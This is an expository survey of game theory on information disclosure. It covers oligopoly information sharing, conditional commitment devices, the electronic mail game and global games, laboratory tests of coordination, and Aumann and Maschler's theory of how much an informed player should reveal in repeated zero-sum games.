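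*Information Transmission* (Gal-Or, 1986) finds the opposite of Vives's pattern for competing goods when costs are private. In price competition, a firm that reveals a low cost leads its rival to expect a low price and cut its own. The rival's price cut hurts a low-cost firm most, because that firm makes the most on each sale it loses. A high-cost firm would like its rival to know its cost, so if firms can prove their costs for free, unravelling starts with the highest-cost firms. *On the robustness of concealing cost information in oligopoly* (Hornig and Stadler, 2006) shows that concealing costs in advance remains the best policy under price competition with any number of firms.

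Studies of quantity competition with more than two firms agree with the top half of the table. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, found that firms reveal everything about their own costs and nothing about the market they share. Clarke (1983) found that firms have no joint reason to pool market information unless they also collude. A competition authority might therefore treat such pooling as a warning sign of collusion, although in Clarke's model society does best if firms share the information and still compete.

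The results looked inconsistent until Raith (1996) fitted nearly all the earlier models into a single model. In Currarini and Feri's account of that model, disclosing news about demand has two effects, because rivals learn about their own profits as well as the sender's. When a firm discloses its private cost, rivals learn only about that firm's profits. They write that a firm always gains when its rivals know more about its profits. The third row of the table is an exception, which their simplified profit formula misses because it omits how a rival's price changes a firm's sales and therefore its total cost.

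An agreement to exchange information can benefit firms even where disclosing alone doesn't, because each firm also learns something. Currarini and Feri find that n firms that choose quantities and are unsure about a common demand gain from pooling their information if ε/δ < 2/(n + 1), where δ measures how much a firm's own output lowers its price and ε how much each rival's output does. Two firms gain if a rival's output has less than two-thirds of the effect of their own, and ten firms only if it has less than 2/11, so the products must differ a good deal. Currarini and Feri also find that two firms in a larger market may share with each other even when all products are identical, if their errors about demand are correlated with other firms' errors, because the pair then learn something about how outsiders will behave without the outsiders learning anything in return.

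### What if an analyst doesn't know who knows what?

All of these predictions depend on knowing exactly what each firm knows, and an outside analyst seldom does. For example, firm 1 might have a spy in firm 2's factory, and firm 2 might know about the spy. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed Bayes correlated equilibrium to find every outcome that could result from what the firms might know.

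A hypothetical mediator knows firm 2's cost and privately recommends an output to each firm. The recommendations may depend on the cost, on each other and on chance. They form a Bayes correlated equilibrium if each possible cost keeps its original probability and each firm, knowing only its own recommendation and what it already knew, has no reason to deviate.

The mediator can be hypothetical. If the firms choose outputs in equilibrium, given whatever they know, neither would have a reason to disobey a mediator who recommended those same outputs. Conversely, any recommendations that the firms would follow are themselves a possible kind of private information. The Bayes correlated equilibria are therefore exactly the outcomes that could arise in Bayesian equilibrium if the firms had some extra information, and an analyst can find them without knowing what that information is.

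In the two-firm example, suppose the analyst knows that firm 2 knows its own cost, but not what else either firm has learned. Firm 1's best output is half the difference between 9 and the output it expects from firm 2. Averaging each firm's best output over everything it might have learned gives an average output of 3 for each firm, whatever they know. Each firm's average profit is the average of its squared output, so it depends on how much its output varies. Whatever else the firms have learned, firm 1's average profit must lie between 9 and 9.4, and firm 2's between 10 and 10.8. Profits are at the lower limits when the cost is hidden from firm 1 and at the upper limits when it is public.

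The limits are much wider in some other games. In Osborne's example, an analyst who doesn't know whether Colin is informed can't rule out a payoff of either 2 or 0.3 for him.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

A player may be able to disclose what it will do as well as what it knows. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives a small example with two players, A and B. A is cautious and judges each move by its worst possible result. Left looks risky, so A would go right and B would get 2. If B truthfully commits to a particular reply to left, A no longer has to fear the worse reply, so A goes left and B gets 3.

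Commitments can also protect a player who has something to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance, and only country 2 knows which.

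A strong country 2 rejects any offer below 0.6, while a weak one accepts 0.2. If country 1 offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak and gets 0.2 from a war when country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.5. So country 1 offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 fights.

Inspectors could prevent the war by measuring country 2's strength, but they would also discover which of two places contains its weak point. Country 1 would then offer 0.6, which is no better for a strong country 2 than fighting, and would also attack the weak point. (Without inspectors it wouldn't risk the attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one.) So a strong country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and unravelling never starts.

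DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution lets each side make its disclosures and actions depend on the other side's commitments. Country 2 could commit to admitting inspectors only if country 1 commits to leaving the weak point alone and to offering 0.65 if country 2 is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. If country 2 is strong, it now gets 0.65 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.35 instead of 0.2. If country 2 is weak, both countries get the same as before.

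In the general version, each player submits a "device", such as a contract or computer program, that can respond to the others' devices. In the equilibria that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, a device reveals its owner's type only to players who have submitted the agreed device. If everyone has submitted it, the devices carry out the agreed plan. If one player hasn't, the others share their types among themselves and punish that player as severely as they can.

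DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these devices can support any payoffs that some plan could produce, as long as each type of each player gets at least what it could secure under such punishment. A player who submits a different device is punished and so can't gain. The supported outcomes include every efficient one that meets this minimum for each type, where efficient means no other plan would help one player without hurting another.

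Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for devices that can't verify types. In that setting a plan must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no type gains by pretending to be another. The peace deal fails this test because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.65. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that the same requirement can block some trades that would benefit both buyer and seller, since each has a reason to misstate how much they value the goods. Conditional disclosure removes the requirement because the plan goes ahead only after the devices have revealed the true types.

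Disclosure without conditions is sometimes enough, as it would be if country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point. But an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), describes an auction in which conditions help even though neither bidder has a weak point. Two firms bid for a prize, the higher bidder wins, and both pay their bids. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and a firm with value s bids s²/2 and earns s²/2 on average. With conditional devices, both firms could reveal their values and let the one with the higher value win with a tiny bid. A firm with value 0.8 would then expect to earn nearly 0.64 instead of 0.32.

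These results rely on the strong assumptions that players can read one another's commitments, trust that they are binding, and verify what others disclose. The theorem also shows only which outcomes are possible. War remains an equilibrium even when the devices are available, and two countries that prefer different peace deals might submit devices that don't match.

Devices that respond only to exact copies of themselves would be fragile, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also design a program that simulates other programs to check whether they disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so with a small probability ε each cooperates without checking. This makes them slightly exploitable: if ε is 1%, a player who cheats can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

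A program that shows its code to others may also reveal the private information it was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed computer, where the copies would read one another's code and report only what they had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the computer would erase its contents. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that their theorem requires.

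## How much do small doubts about what others know matter?

Payoffs are common knowledge when every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. People check a few of these levels at most. In some games, a doubt many levels up changes what players should do, so even a large finite number of levels is not nearly as good as common knowledge.

Suppose Rowena and Colin can each buy machines for a new thread. Investing pays t if the other invests too and t − 1 if not, while staying out pays 0. Whatever the other does, it is best to stay out if t is below 0 and to invest if t is above 1. If t is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria without randomizing, one where both invest and one where both stay out. A player who thinks the other will invest with probability p expects t − (1 − p) from investing, and so should invest only if p is at least 1 − t. For example,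 if t is 0.4, p must be at least 0.6.

### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) imagined two players whose computers automatically confirm each other's messages. Weinstein and Yildiz use the investment payoffs in their version of the game in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007). The value of t is either 0.4 or −0.4, with equal probability, and only Rowena sees which. If it is 0.4, her computer sends Colin a message. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability ε. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action.

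If t is −0.4, Rowena stays out. If Colin has received nothing, he thinks t is probably −0.4, so he stays out too.

Now suppose Rowena has seen that t is 0.4, but her message has brought no confirmation. Either her message went missing, which has probability ε, or it arrived and Colin's confirmation went missing, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that the missing message is her own is therefore

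ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε),

which is more than one half. In that case Colin has received nothing and stays out. So the chance that he invests is less than one half, and since she needs 0.6, she stays out.

Next suppose Colin has received Rowena's message but no reply to his confirmation. By the same calculation, he thinks it more likely than not that his confirmation was lost, in which case Rowena has none and stays out. So he stays out too. The same argument applies to Rowena with one confirmation, to Colin with two messages, and so on, so both stay out however many confirmations they receive.

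If 1% of messages go missing, the computers send 100 on average. The players then typically have about a hundred levels of knowledge that t is 0.4, and still neither invests. If it were common knowledge that t is 0.4, investing would be an equilibrium and would earn them 0.4 each. Rubinstein called the example paradoxical and compared it to the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals must attack together but can't rely on their messengers. According to *Faulty Communication*, the result still holds when the timing of the messages is more realistic, and in some versions with more than two players.

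The argument depends on the payoffs. If the good value of t were 0.6, Rowena would need only a 0.4 chance that Colin invests. When her message is unconfirmed, that chance could still be almost 0.5, so she could invest, and the argument would stop there.

### Seeing the payoffs slightly wrong

Slightly inaccurate information about payoffs is more common than endless exchanges of confirmations. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied what they called global games, in which chance draws the payoffs from a range of possibilities and each player observes them with a small error.

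Suppose t is equally likely to take any value in a wide range that extends below 0 and above 1. Each player sees a signal equal to t plus an independent error, which is equally likely to take any value from −0.1 to 0.1. A player with signal x expects t to be x on average, and thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below x.

A player with a signal below 0 stays out. Now suppose that everyone with a signal below some cutoff c stays out. A player whose signal is exactly c then believes the other player will stay out with probability at least 1/2, and so expects at most c − 1/2 from investing. If c is below 1/2, this is a loss, so players with signals slightly above c should stay out as well. With these errors, the first three rounds of reasoning raise the cutoff from 0 to about 0.11, 0.19 and 0.25, and further rounds bring it arbitrarily close to 1/2.

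The same reasoning works downwards from 1. A player with a signal above 1 invests. If everyone with a signal above some number d invests, a player whose signal is exactly d expects a payoff of at least d − 1/2 from investing, which is a gain if d is above 1/2. Together, the upward and downward arguments leave only one strategy, which is to invest if the signal is above 1/2 and stay out if it is below.

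Smaller errors don't move the cutoff. Suppose t is 0.4, both players see 0.4, and errors are at most 0.001. Each knows that the other's signal could be as low as 0.398. A player who saw 0.398 would in turn think the other's signal could be as low as 0.396, and so on. After about 200 steps, the chain reaches signals below 0, which make staying out best whatever the other does.

The cutoff is 1/2 because a player at the cutoff thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. In a symmetric game like this one, Harsanyi and Selten call an equilibrium risk dominant if its action is best against those even odds. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions each, players must choose the risk-dominant action as the noise vanishes. In the bolts and nuts game, coarse thread does better against even odds, so it is risk dominant, and it is also the outcome both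 players prefer. In the investment game with t = 0.4, staying out is risk dominant, although both players would earn more if both invested.

*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) gives a condition that covers both examples. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is best whenever that player thinks the others will play their part with probability p or more. With t = 0.4, staying out is 0.4-dominant. The belief potential of an information structure measures how strongly a doubt passes from one type to the next. In the electronic mail game it is 1/(2 − ε), the probability a player assigns to their last message having been lost, and in the global game it is 1/2. An equilibrium is the only outcome left if its p is below the belief potential, as 0.4 is in both games.

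### Other kinds of noise

Public information can move the cutoff a long way. In an example by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, which Weinstein and Yildiz work through, both players see a public forecast y, and t is normally distributed around it. Their private signals have normal errors and are so much more accurate than the forecast that it hardly affects their estimates of t. As the errors shrink, the cutoff approaches the solution of

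x = Φ(√π · (x − y)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A forecast of 0.5 leaves the cutoff at 1/2, a forecast of 0.75 lowers it to about 0.14, and a forecast of 0.25 raises it to about 0.86. If t is 0.4, the players therefore invest after the high forecast and stay out after the low one, although in both cases they are almost certain that t is close to 0.4. The forecast matters because it affects what a player at the cutoff expects the other's signal to be.

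For games with more players or more actions, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that vanishing noise still leaves a single outcome if each player's incentive to choose a higher action rises with the others' actions. But which outcome it leaves may depend on fine details of the noise. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) describes Veiel's (2025) result that the outcome may not be unique when two players choose among many actions and receive signals about several features of the payoffs. This is because better responses can form a cycle, and the reasoning then follows the cycle instead of narrowing to one outcome.

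### Which doubts select which equilibrium?

Theorists use rules called refinements to choose among equilibria. One picks the equilibrium everybody prefers, and another picks the risk-dominant one. The electronic mail game seems to support risk dominance, but Weinstein and Yildiz get the opposite result by changing one number.

Suppose t is either 0.4 or 1.2, and half of all messages go missing. As before, Rowena's computer sends a message only if t is 0.4. If t is 1.2, she invests whatever Colin does. A Colin who has received nothing puts the chance of this at 2/3, so he invests. A Rowena whose message has brought no confirmation puts the chance that it went missing at 1/(2 − 1/2), which is also 2/3. She needs only a 0.6 chance that Colin invests, so she invests too, and so does everyone further along the chain. (The argument needs a high rate of loss. If 1% of messages went missing, she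 would put that chance at only 0.503.)

A Rowena who has ten confirmations in this game and one who has ten in the original game both know that t is 0.4, know that Colin knows it, and so on for about twenty levels, yet one must invest and the other must stay out.

Weinstein and Yildiz proved that something similar happens in every game with finitely many players and actions, provided that for each action there are some possible payoffs at which it would be best whatever the others did. Their result applies to any type from a model with finitely many types, and to any of its actions that survives the repeated removal of actions that are never best responses. For any number k, there is another type whose first k levels of belief are almost the same and for whom this action is the only one that survives. It remains the only one after further small changes in that type's beliefs.

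The proof builds such types one level at a time. In the bolts and nuts game, fine thread is Rowena's best choice if she expects Colin to cut fine. Suppose she expects this because she thinks he is wrongly convinced that he has a foreign buyer for fine nuts, which would make fine his best choice whatever she does. She still believes the original payoff table, but cutting fine is now her only reasonable choice. The next step gives Colin accurate beliefs about the payoffs too, but has him expect to face this Rowena. Repeating this step moves the mistaken belief to an arbitrarily high level of beliefs about beliefs.

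A theorist who can measure beliefs only up to some finite level can't tell these types apart. A prediction that is correct whichever of them is the true one must therefore hold for every action left after the repeated discarding. For bolts and nuts, both threads are left, so the theorist can't safely predict either, whatever refinement they use and even if they require a common prior.

The theorem also changes how one might read a game with several equilibria. Types with only one action left form an open and dense set among all possible types. This means that every type has one of these types arbitrarily close to it, and that small enough changes in the beliefs of a type with one action left don't change its action. A type with several actions left lies on the boundary between regions where each of those actions is the only one left. On this view, the original payoff table doesn't settle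 which thread the players will choose because it simplifies several situations in which they would choose differently.

The same problem arises in repeated games, which already have a great many equilibria. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, show that some small change in beliefs can make any given payoffs the only possible ones, provided that some way of playing could produce them and that they give each player at least what they could secure for themselves.

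### When are two beliefs close?

These results treat two players as similar if they agree on enough levels of belief. Closeness can also be measured using common p-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed in 1989 as a replacement for common knowledge that doesn't require certainty at any level. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines an event as common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on for every level.

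In the original electronic mail game, it is not common p-belief that t is 0.4 for any p of 1/2 or more, however many messages arrive. The result changes if the computers stop after the first message and 1% of messages go missing. If Colin receives the message, he is certain that t is 0.4, and Rowena is 99% sure that he has received it. It is then common 0.99-belief that t is 0.4. Both can invest in equilibrium when the message arrives, and Rowena expects 0.39 from investing. With fewer messages, the players have fewer levels of knowledge but can coordinate, because nobody is waiting for a confirmation that might have gone missing.

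Monderer and Samet proved that if the payoffs are common p-belief for a high enough p, every equilibrium of the game with known payoffs survives at least approximately. Weinstein and Yildiz object that checking this condition requires knowing the entire infinite chain of beliefs. That is true for a theorist who must measure the beliefs level by level, but a public announcement can make something common p-belief all at once if everyone is nearly sure that everyone else was listening.

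Another approach measures how close two games are before the players receive any information. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, call an equilibrium robust if every game that almost always has the same payoffs has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. By this standard, investing at t = 0.4 isn't robust. Suppose t is −0.4 once in a thousand times, and each message is lost with the same probability. If Colin receives no message, he thinks it about equally likely that t is −0.4 or that the message was lost, so he stays out, and the rest of the argument follows as before. Nobody ever invests, although t is 0.4 in 99.9% of cases.

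No such game makes investing the only outcome. In the example where investing was the only outcome, t was 1.2 half the time, and messages had to be lost so often that long chains of confirmations were rare. The public forecast, too, can move the cutoff far from 1/2 only when its error is much larger than usual. Kajii and Morris find that an equilibrium is robust if it satisfies a generalization of risk dominance or if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium. But many games have no robust equilibrium, including some with strict equilibria, in which any player who deviated alone would do worse.

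The choice between these standards depends partly on whether the lottery over types is real, which Gul and Aumann disagreed about. Bidders who enter the same kind of auction every week may know roughly how often each situation arises, and can ignore the very rare ones. Weinstein and Yildiz argue that if there was never a lottery, closeness should depend on the players' present beliefs. They also note that without a common prior, a game has a robust equilibrium only if all players but one have an action that is best whatever the others do.

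Some theorists define two types as close only if they behave similarly. By that definition, a player with many confirmations is never close to one with common knowledge, and the discontinuity disappears. But a theorist still can't tell whether two types are close in this sense by measuring a finite number of levels.

The assumption of rich payoffs is also open to question. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* points out that the assumption drops all common knowledge about payoffs, which is too strict a test in many settings. If it is common knowledge in the investment game that t can't exceed 1, nobody would ever invest alone. Both staying out is then always an equilibrium, so investing can't become the only outcome, whatever doubts the players have.

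### Public and private signals in the laboratory

Global games became popular as models of currency crises. If enough speculators sell a currency, the central bank has to devalue it and they profit, but a speculator who sells alone loses money. When everyone knows the state of the economy, the models may have two equilibria, so some economists worried that public information would make crises unpredictable. The models have only one equilibrium when speculators' private information is accurate enough.

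Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested this with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Each of 25 sessions had 15 participants, who made ten choices between a safe and a risky option in each of 16 rounds. The computer drew a number Y between 10 and 90 for each choice. The safe option paid 20 in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid Y if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise, and the number needed fell as Y rose. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each person saw a private signal within 10 of Y.

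Nearly everyone settled on a threshold above which they chose the risky option. The table shows the average value of Y above which the risky option succeeded, excluding two sessions with experienced participants.

| Safe payoff | People needed when Y is 50 | Threshold everyone would prefer | Predicted with private signals | Observed, public | Observed, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 32.4 | 26.6 | 29.4 |
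| 20 | 8 | 20 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 61.0 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 |

Public information lowered the threshold by only 2.45 on average. This made a successful attack about 3 percentage points more likely, but no harder to predict. Within a session, the range of Y in which the risky option sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed averaged 2.6 with public information and 3.7 with private signals. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), concludes that thresholds respond to changes in the payoffs as the theory predicts. The predicted values of the thresholds are often wrong, particularly when the safe option pays 50.

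Heinemann and colleagues doubt that telling everybody the same number creates common knowledge, because other experiments suggest that people reason through no more than about three levels of beliefs. Thresholds also depended on experience. When the safe option paid 20, they were about 5 lower in groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50. Participants may have learned to trust one another to take the risk in those earlier rounds, when success required fewer people.

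The theory does worse in a later test. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* (2020), Szkup and Trevino varied the accuracy of private signals. Students at New York University played in fixed pairs for 50 rounds. The risky action cost 18 and paid back a random amount, averaging 50, usually only if both players chose it. The table shows results from the last 25 rounds for the first 144 students. It leaves out the roughly 7% of those with imperfect signals who didn't follow a clear threshold.

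| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything from 18 to 100 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |

In theory, people with inaccurate signals should rely more on the high average and take more risks, but they took fewer. As signals became very accurate, thresholds should have approached 36, the risk-dominant level, but they moved towards 18, the best level for both players. With perfect information, over 77% of participants chose a threshold of exactly 18. Playing with the same partner might have helped participants choose thresholds near 18, but Szkup and Trevino found similar thresholds with accurate signals when participants changed partners every round.

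They then asked 58 more students how likely the other player was to take the risk. Those with accurate signals were too optimistic, and those with inaccurate signals were too pessimistic. The theory predicts that a player near the threshold becomes less sure of the other's action as signals improve. But these students seem to have become more confident about their partners because they were more confident about the payoff.

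Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, examines why global-game theory nevertheless predicts many choices correctly in games where all players are alike. In such games, the theory gives the same answer as a simple rule in which each player assumes that the share of others who take the risk is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and chooses the best response. When the players differ, the theory and the rule can give different answers, and in Heinemann's experiment the rule predicted people's choices better.

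## Why would an informed player reveal only part of what it knows?

A player who knows more than others about the payoffs can rarely act on that knowledge without revealing some of it. Hart (1982), in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives the example of someone who learns that a small company has developed a valuable new product. Buying many shares at once would lead other traders to guess the reason, and the price would jump. Buying only a few keeps the secret but earns little, so the best purchase is somewhere in between. The other traders can't be sure what the purchase means, because it may be a bluff to drive up the price.

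Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed a theory of such situations in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their basic model, two players repeat a zero-sum game whose payoff table is chosen at random once, before the first round. One player learns which table was chosen, and the other knows only the probability of each table. Both see all the actions, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs, which would soon reveal the table. Each player tries to maximize their average payoff over a very long run.

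### When to ignore what you know

Suppose that in every round Rowena picks a row and Colin picks a column, and he owes her the amount shown, which he pays when the game ends. A fair coin toss determined whether the state is A or B, and only Rowena saw the result.

| | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a single round, Rowena should choose top in state A and bottom in state B. Colin can't tell which column is safe, so she earns 1/2 on average. If she does the same in a long game, Colin learns the state from her first move and from then on picks the column where he loses nothing.

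The informed player does better by ignoring what she saw and choosing her row by a coin toss in every round. Colin then learns nothing, and she earns 1/4 per round on average whatever he does. Renault explains in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* that this is the most she can secure in the long run.

If Rowena instead owes Colin 1 wherever he used to owe her 1, she can avoid paying anything by choosing bottom in state A and top in state B. Her choice reveals the state to Colin, but he can't use the information.

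### When to reveal some of it

Neither approach works in a third game, which *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) credits to Shmuel Zamir.

| | A, left | A, middle | A, right | B, left | B, middle | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Colin can bet on the state by choosing middle or left. If he chooses middle, he loses nothing in state A and 4 in state B. If he chooses left, he loses 4 in state A and nothing in state B. He can also choose right, in which case he loses 2 if Rowena's row matches the state (top in A, bottom in B) and gains 2 if it doesn't.

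If Rowena always matches, she reveals the state, and Colin bets on it correctly for the rest of the game, so her long-run average payoff is 0. If she ignores the state, Colin chooses Right and wins as often as he loses, so her average is again 0.

Suppose instead that she chooses a row at random once, at the start, taking the matching row with probability 3/4 and the other row with probability 1/4, and then plays that row forever. When Colin sees top, he puts the chance of A at 3/4. He learns nothing more after that, because her later moves only repeat the first. The table shows how she would do with this and other probabilities of matching.

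| Chance that her row matches | Colin's average cost if he bets on the likelier state | Colin's average cost if he chooses right | What Rowena can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If she reveals more, Colin's bet becomes safer, but if she reveals less, her row matches less often and he loses less by playing right. When her row matches with probability 3/4, his expected loss is the same whether he bets or plays right, and she earns 1 per round.

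### The smallest concave function

Aumann and Maschler found a general method for deciding how much to reveal. Let p be Colin's probability for state A, and let u(p) be the value of the game in which Rowena ignores what she knows. Both players then face the average of the two tables, so

u(p) = max over x of min over y of Σ xᵢ yⱼ · (p·Aᵢⱼ + (1 − p)·Bᵢⱼ),

where x and y are the probabilities with which they choose each row and column. In the third game, u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4 − 4p and |4p − 2|. Its graph is shaped like an M. It is 0 when p is 0, 1/2 or 1, and it peaks at 1 when p is 1/4 or 3/4.

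A signal from Rowena moves Colin from his old belief p to one of several new beliefs. The new beliefs must average to p, since otherwise he could have predicted which way he would change his mind. Conversely, Rowena can produce any set of beliefs that averages to p, a result Renault calls the splitting lemma. To send a signal with total probability λ that leaves Colin with belief q, she sends it with probability λq/p in state A and λ(1 − q)/(1 − p) in state B.

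For example, suppose the chance of A is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The informed player plays top with probability 0.5625 in state A and 0.125 in state B, so Colin sees top three times in ten. He then believes the chance of A is 3/4 if he sees top and 1/4 otherwise.

After the signal, she plays the average game for Colin's new belief and earns the value of u there. Her expected payoff is therefore an average of points on the graph of u, which lies on a straight line between them. The most she can get this way is the height of the highest such line above p. These heights form the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, which Aumann and Maschler write as cav u. (A function is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. One can picture cav u as a string pulled tight over the graph of u.)

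In the third game, the string is flat at height 1 from 1/4 to 3/4 and follows u outside that range. So if the chance of A is 0.1, Rowena should reveal nothing and accept 0.4 per round. In the first game, u(p) is p(1 − p), which is concave, so no signal helps. With the payments reversed, u(p) is −p(1 − p), which lies below the line joining its ends, so she should reveal everything.

### Why Rowena can't do better

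Suppose first that Colin knows Rowena's strategy, updates his belief after every round, and plays the best column mix for the average table at his current belief. To earn more than u in some round, Rowena must let her row depend on the state, which changes his belief. Her extra payoff in that round is at most M times the expected size of that change, where M is the largest payoff in the tables.

But Colin's belief can't keep moving. Because his belief changes by zero on average, the expected squares of all its changes add up to at most p(1 − p), or 1/4 if the odds are even. Over T rounds, the average change is therefore at most about 1/(2√T). Adding up the effects for every state k, with prior probability pₖ, Renault shows that Rowena's average payoff over T rounds can't exceed

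cav u(p) + M · Σ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) / √T.

In the third game this limit is 1 + 4/√T, which is 1.4 for 100 rounds and 1.04 for 10,000. She can secure 1 in a game of any length, so her long-run value is exactly 1. In a single round she could get 2 by matching the state, because Colin would have no later round in which to use what he learned.

For some games, the error really is of the order of 1/√T. Jean-François Mertens and Zamir studied a game of T rounds in which knowing the state is worth about 0.4/√T per round if the odds are even, where 0.4 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre. This value falls to zero as T grows, but Rowena's total gain rises from about 4 over 100 rounds to about 40 over 10,000. If Colin sees only noisy signals of her actions, the error can shrink more slowly, on the order of 1/∛T.

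In practice, Colin doesn't know Rowena's strategy, so he can't calculate these beliefs. He can instead use a method based on David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability. He keeps two running averages, one of what he would owe per round if the state were A and one of what he would owe if it were B. He can work out both because he sees all the actions. He aims to bring both down to 1 or less.

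Suppose the averages are 1.3 for A and 1.1 for B. They exceed the target by 0.3 and 0.1, so he acts as if A were three times as likely as B. He might then choose middle, where he loses 0 in A and 4 in B, a weighted average of 1. Since u is never above 1, he can always find a column, or a mix of columns, with a weighted average loss of at most 1. This pulls the averages back towards the target, and by Blackwell's theorem any excess shrinks at a rate of 1/√T.

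The targets come from a straight line that touches cav u at the original odds and never falls below it. If the chance of A is 0.1, the targets are 4 for A and 0 for B, and Colin meets them by always choosing left.

### Moving states and double secrets

Rowena can use her knowledge more freely if it goes out of date. Renault considers a version of the first game in which the state stays the same from one round to the next with probability α. If α is 1/2, Colin learns nothing about the present state from past rows, and Rowena earns 1/2 per round. At α = 2/3 she earns 0.4, and if the state never changes she earns 1/4. The value is much harder to compute when α is between 2/3 and 1.

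The theory also requires Rowena to know Colin's odds. Sylvain Sorin and Zamir found a game in which she knows the state but isn't sure what odds he has been given, and the infinite version of that game has no value. The same can happen if each player has private information. In an example by Mertens and Zamir, the row player can guarantee no more than −1/4, while the column player can't guarantee to keep her below 0. The values of the finite versions still converge as the number of rounds grows.

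### Computing what to reveal

Aumann and Maschler's theorem doesn't give a way to find the best signal in a large game. Gilpin and Sandholm note that the obvious way to write the problem for a computer is non-convex, so standard methods may get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. They restrict Colin's possible beliefs to an evenly spaced grid. For each belief on the grid, the computer finds u by linear programming, a fast method for problems whose constraints are all straight lines. One more linear program then finds the best mixture of grid beliefs that averages to the prior.

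With two states and payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the error is at most the spacing of the grid. In Zamir's game, a grid of tenths misses both peaks and gives Rowena a strategy worth 0.8, while a grid of hundredths includes the peaks, at 1/4 and 3/4, and gives her the full 1. No method of this kind can be exact for every game, because the best probabilities are sometimes irrational, and a linear program with rational data always has a rational solution.

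The method is quick for any number of actions but not for many states. With a spacing of one hundredth, the grid has 101 points for two states, 5,151 for three, about 4.6 million for five and over 4 trillion for ten. Once the value is known, the uninformed player's strategy is easier to compute, because Blackwell's method requires solving only one linear program per round.

### When both players can gain

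In a zero-sum game, Colin can use whatever he learns only against Rowena. If their interests partly agree, she may want to tell him something in return for his cooperation. Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns described simple equilibria of this kind, called joint plans. Rowena uses her first few moves as a code for a message. Both players then follow a schedule of actions that depends on the message, and if either departs from it, the other punishes that player for the rest of the game. Sending the message doesn't change either player's long-run average payoff, because it takes only a few rounds.

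Rowena must have no reason to send the wrong message, so the messages she might send in state A must all earn her the same there, and no other message may earn her more. Each player must also earn at least as much as they would if the other punished them. Sorin proved in 1983 that such a plan always exists with two states, and Robert Simon, Stanisław Spież and Henryk Toruńczyk extended this to any finite number of states in 1995.

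Hart (1985), in *Nonzero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, characterizes all the equilibria, including ones in which Rowena reveals what she knows in steps. Between the steps, the players may hold what Aumann and Maschler called a jointly controlled lottery. Each player picks one of two actions with equal probability. If their choices match, they follow one plan, and otherwise another. Neither can change the odds alone, because the other's choice is equally likely to match or not.

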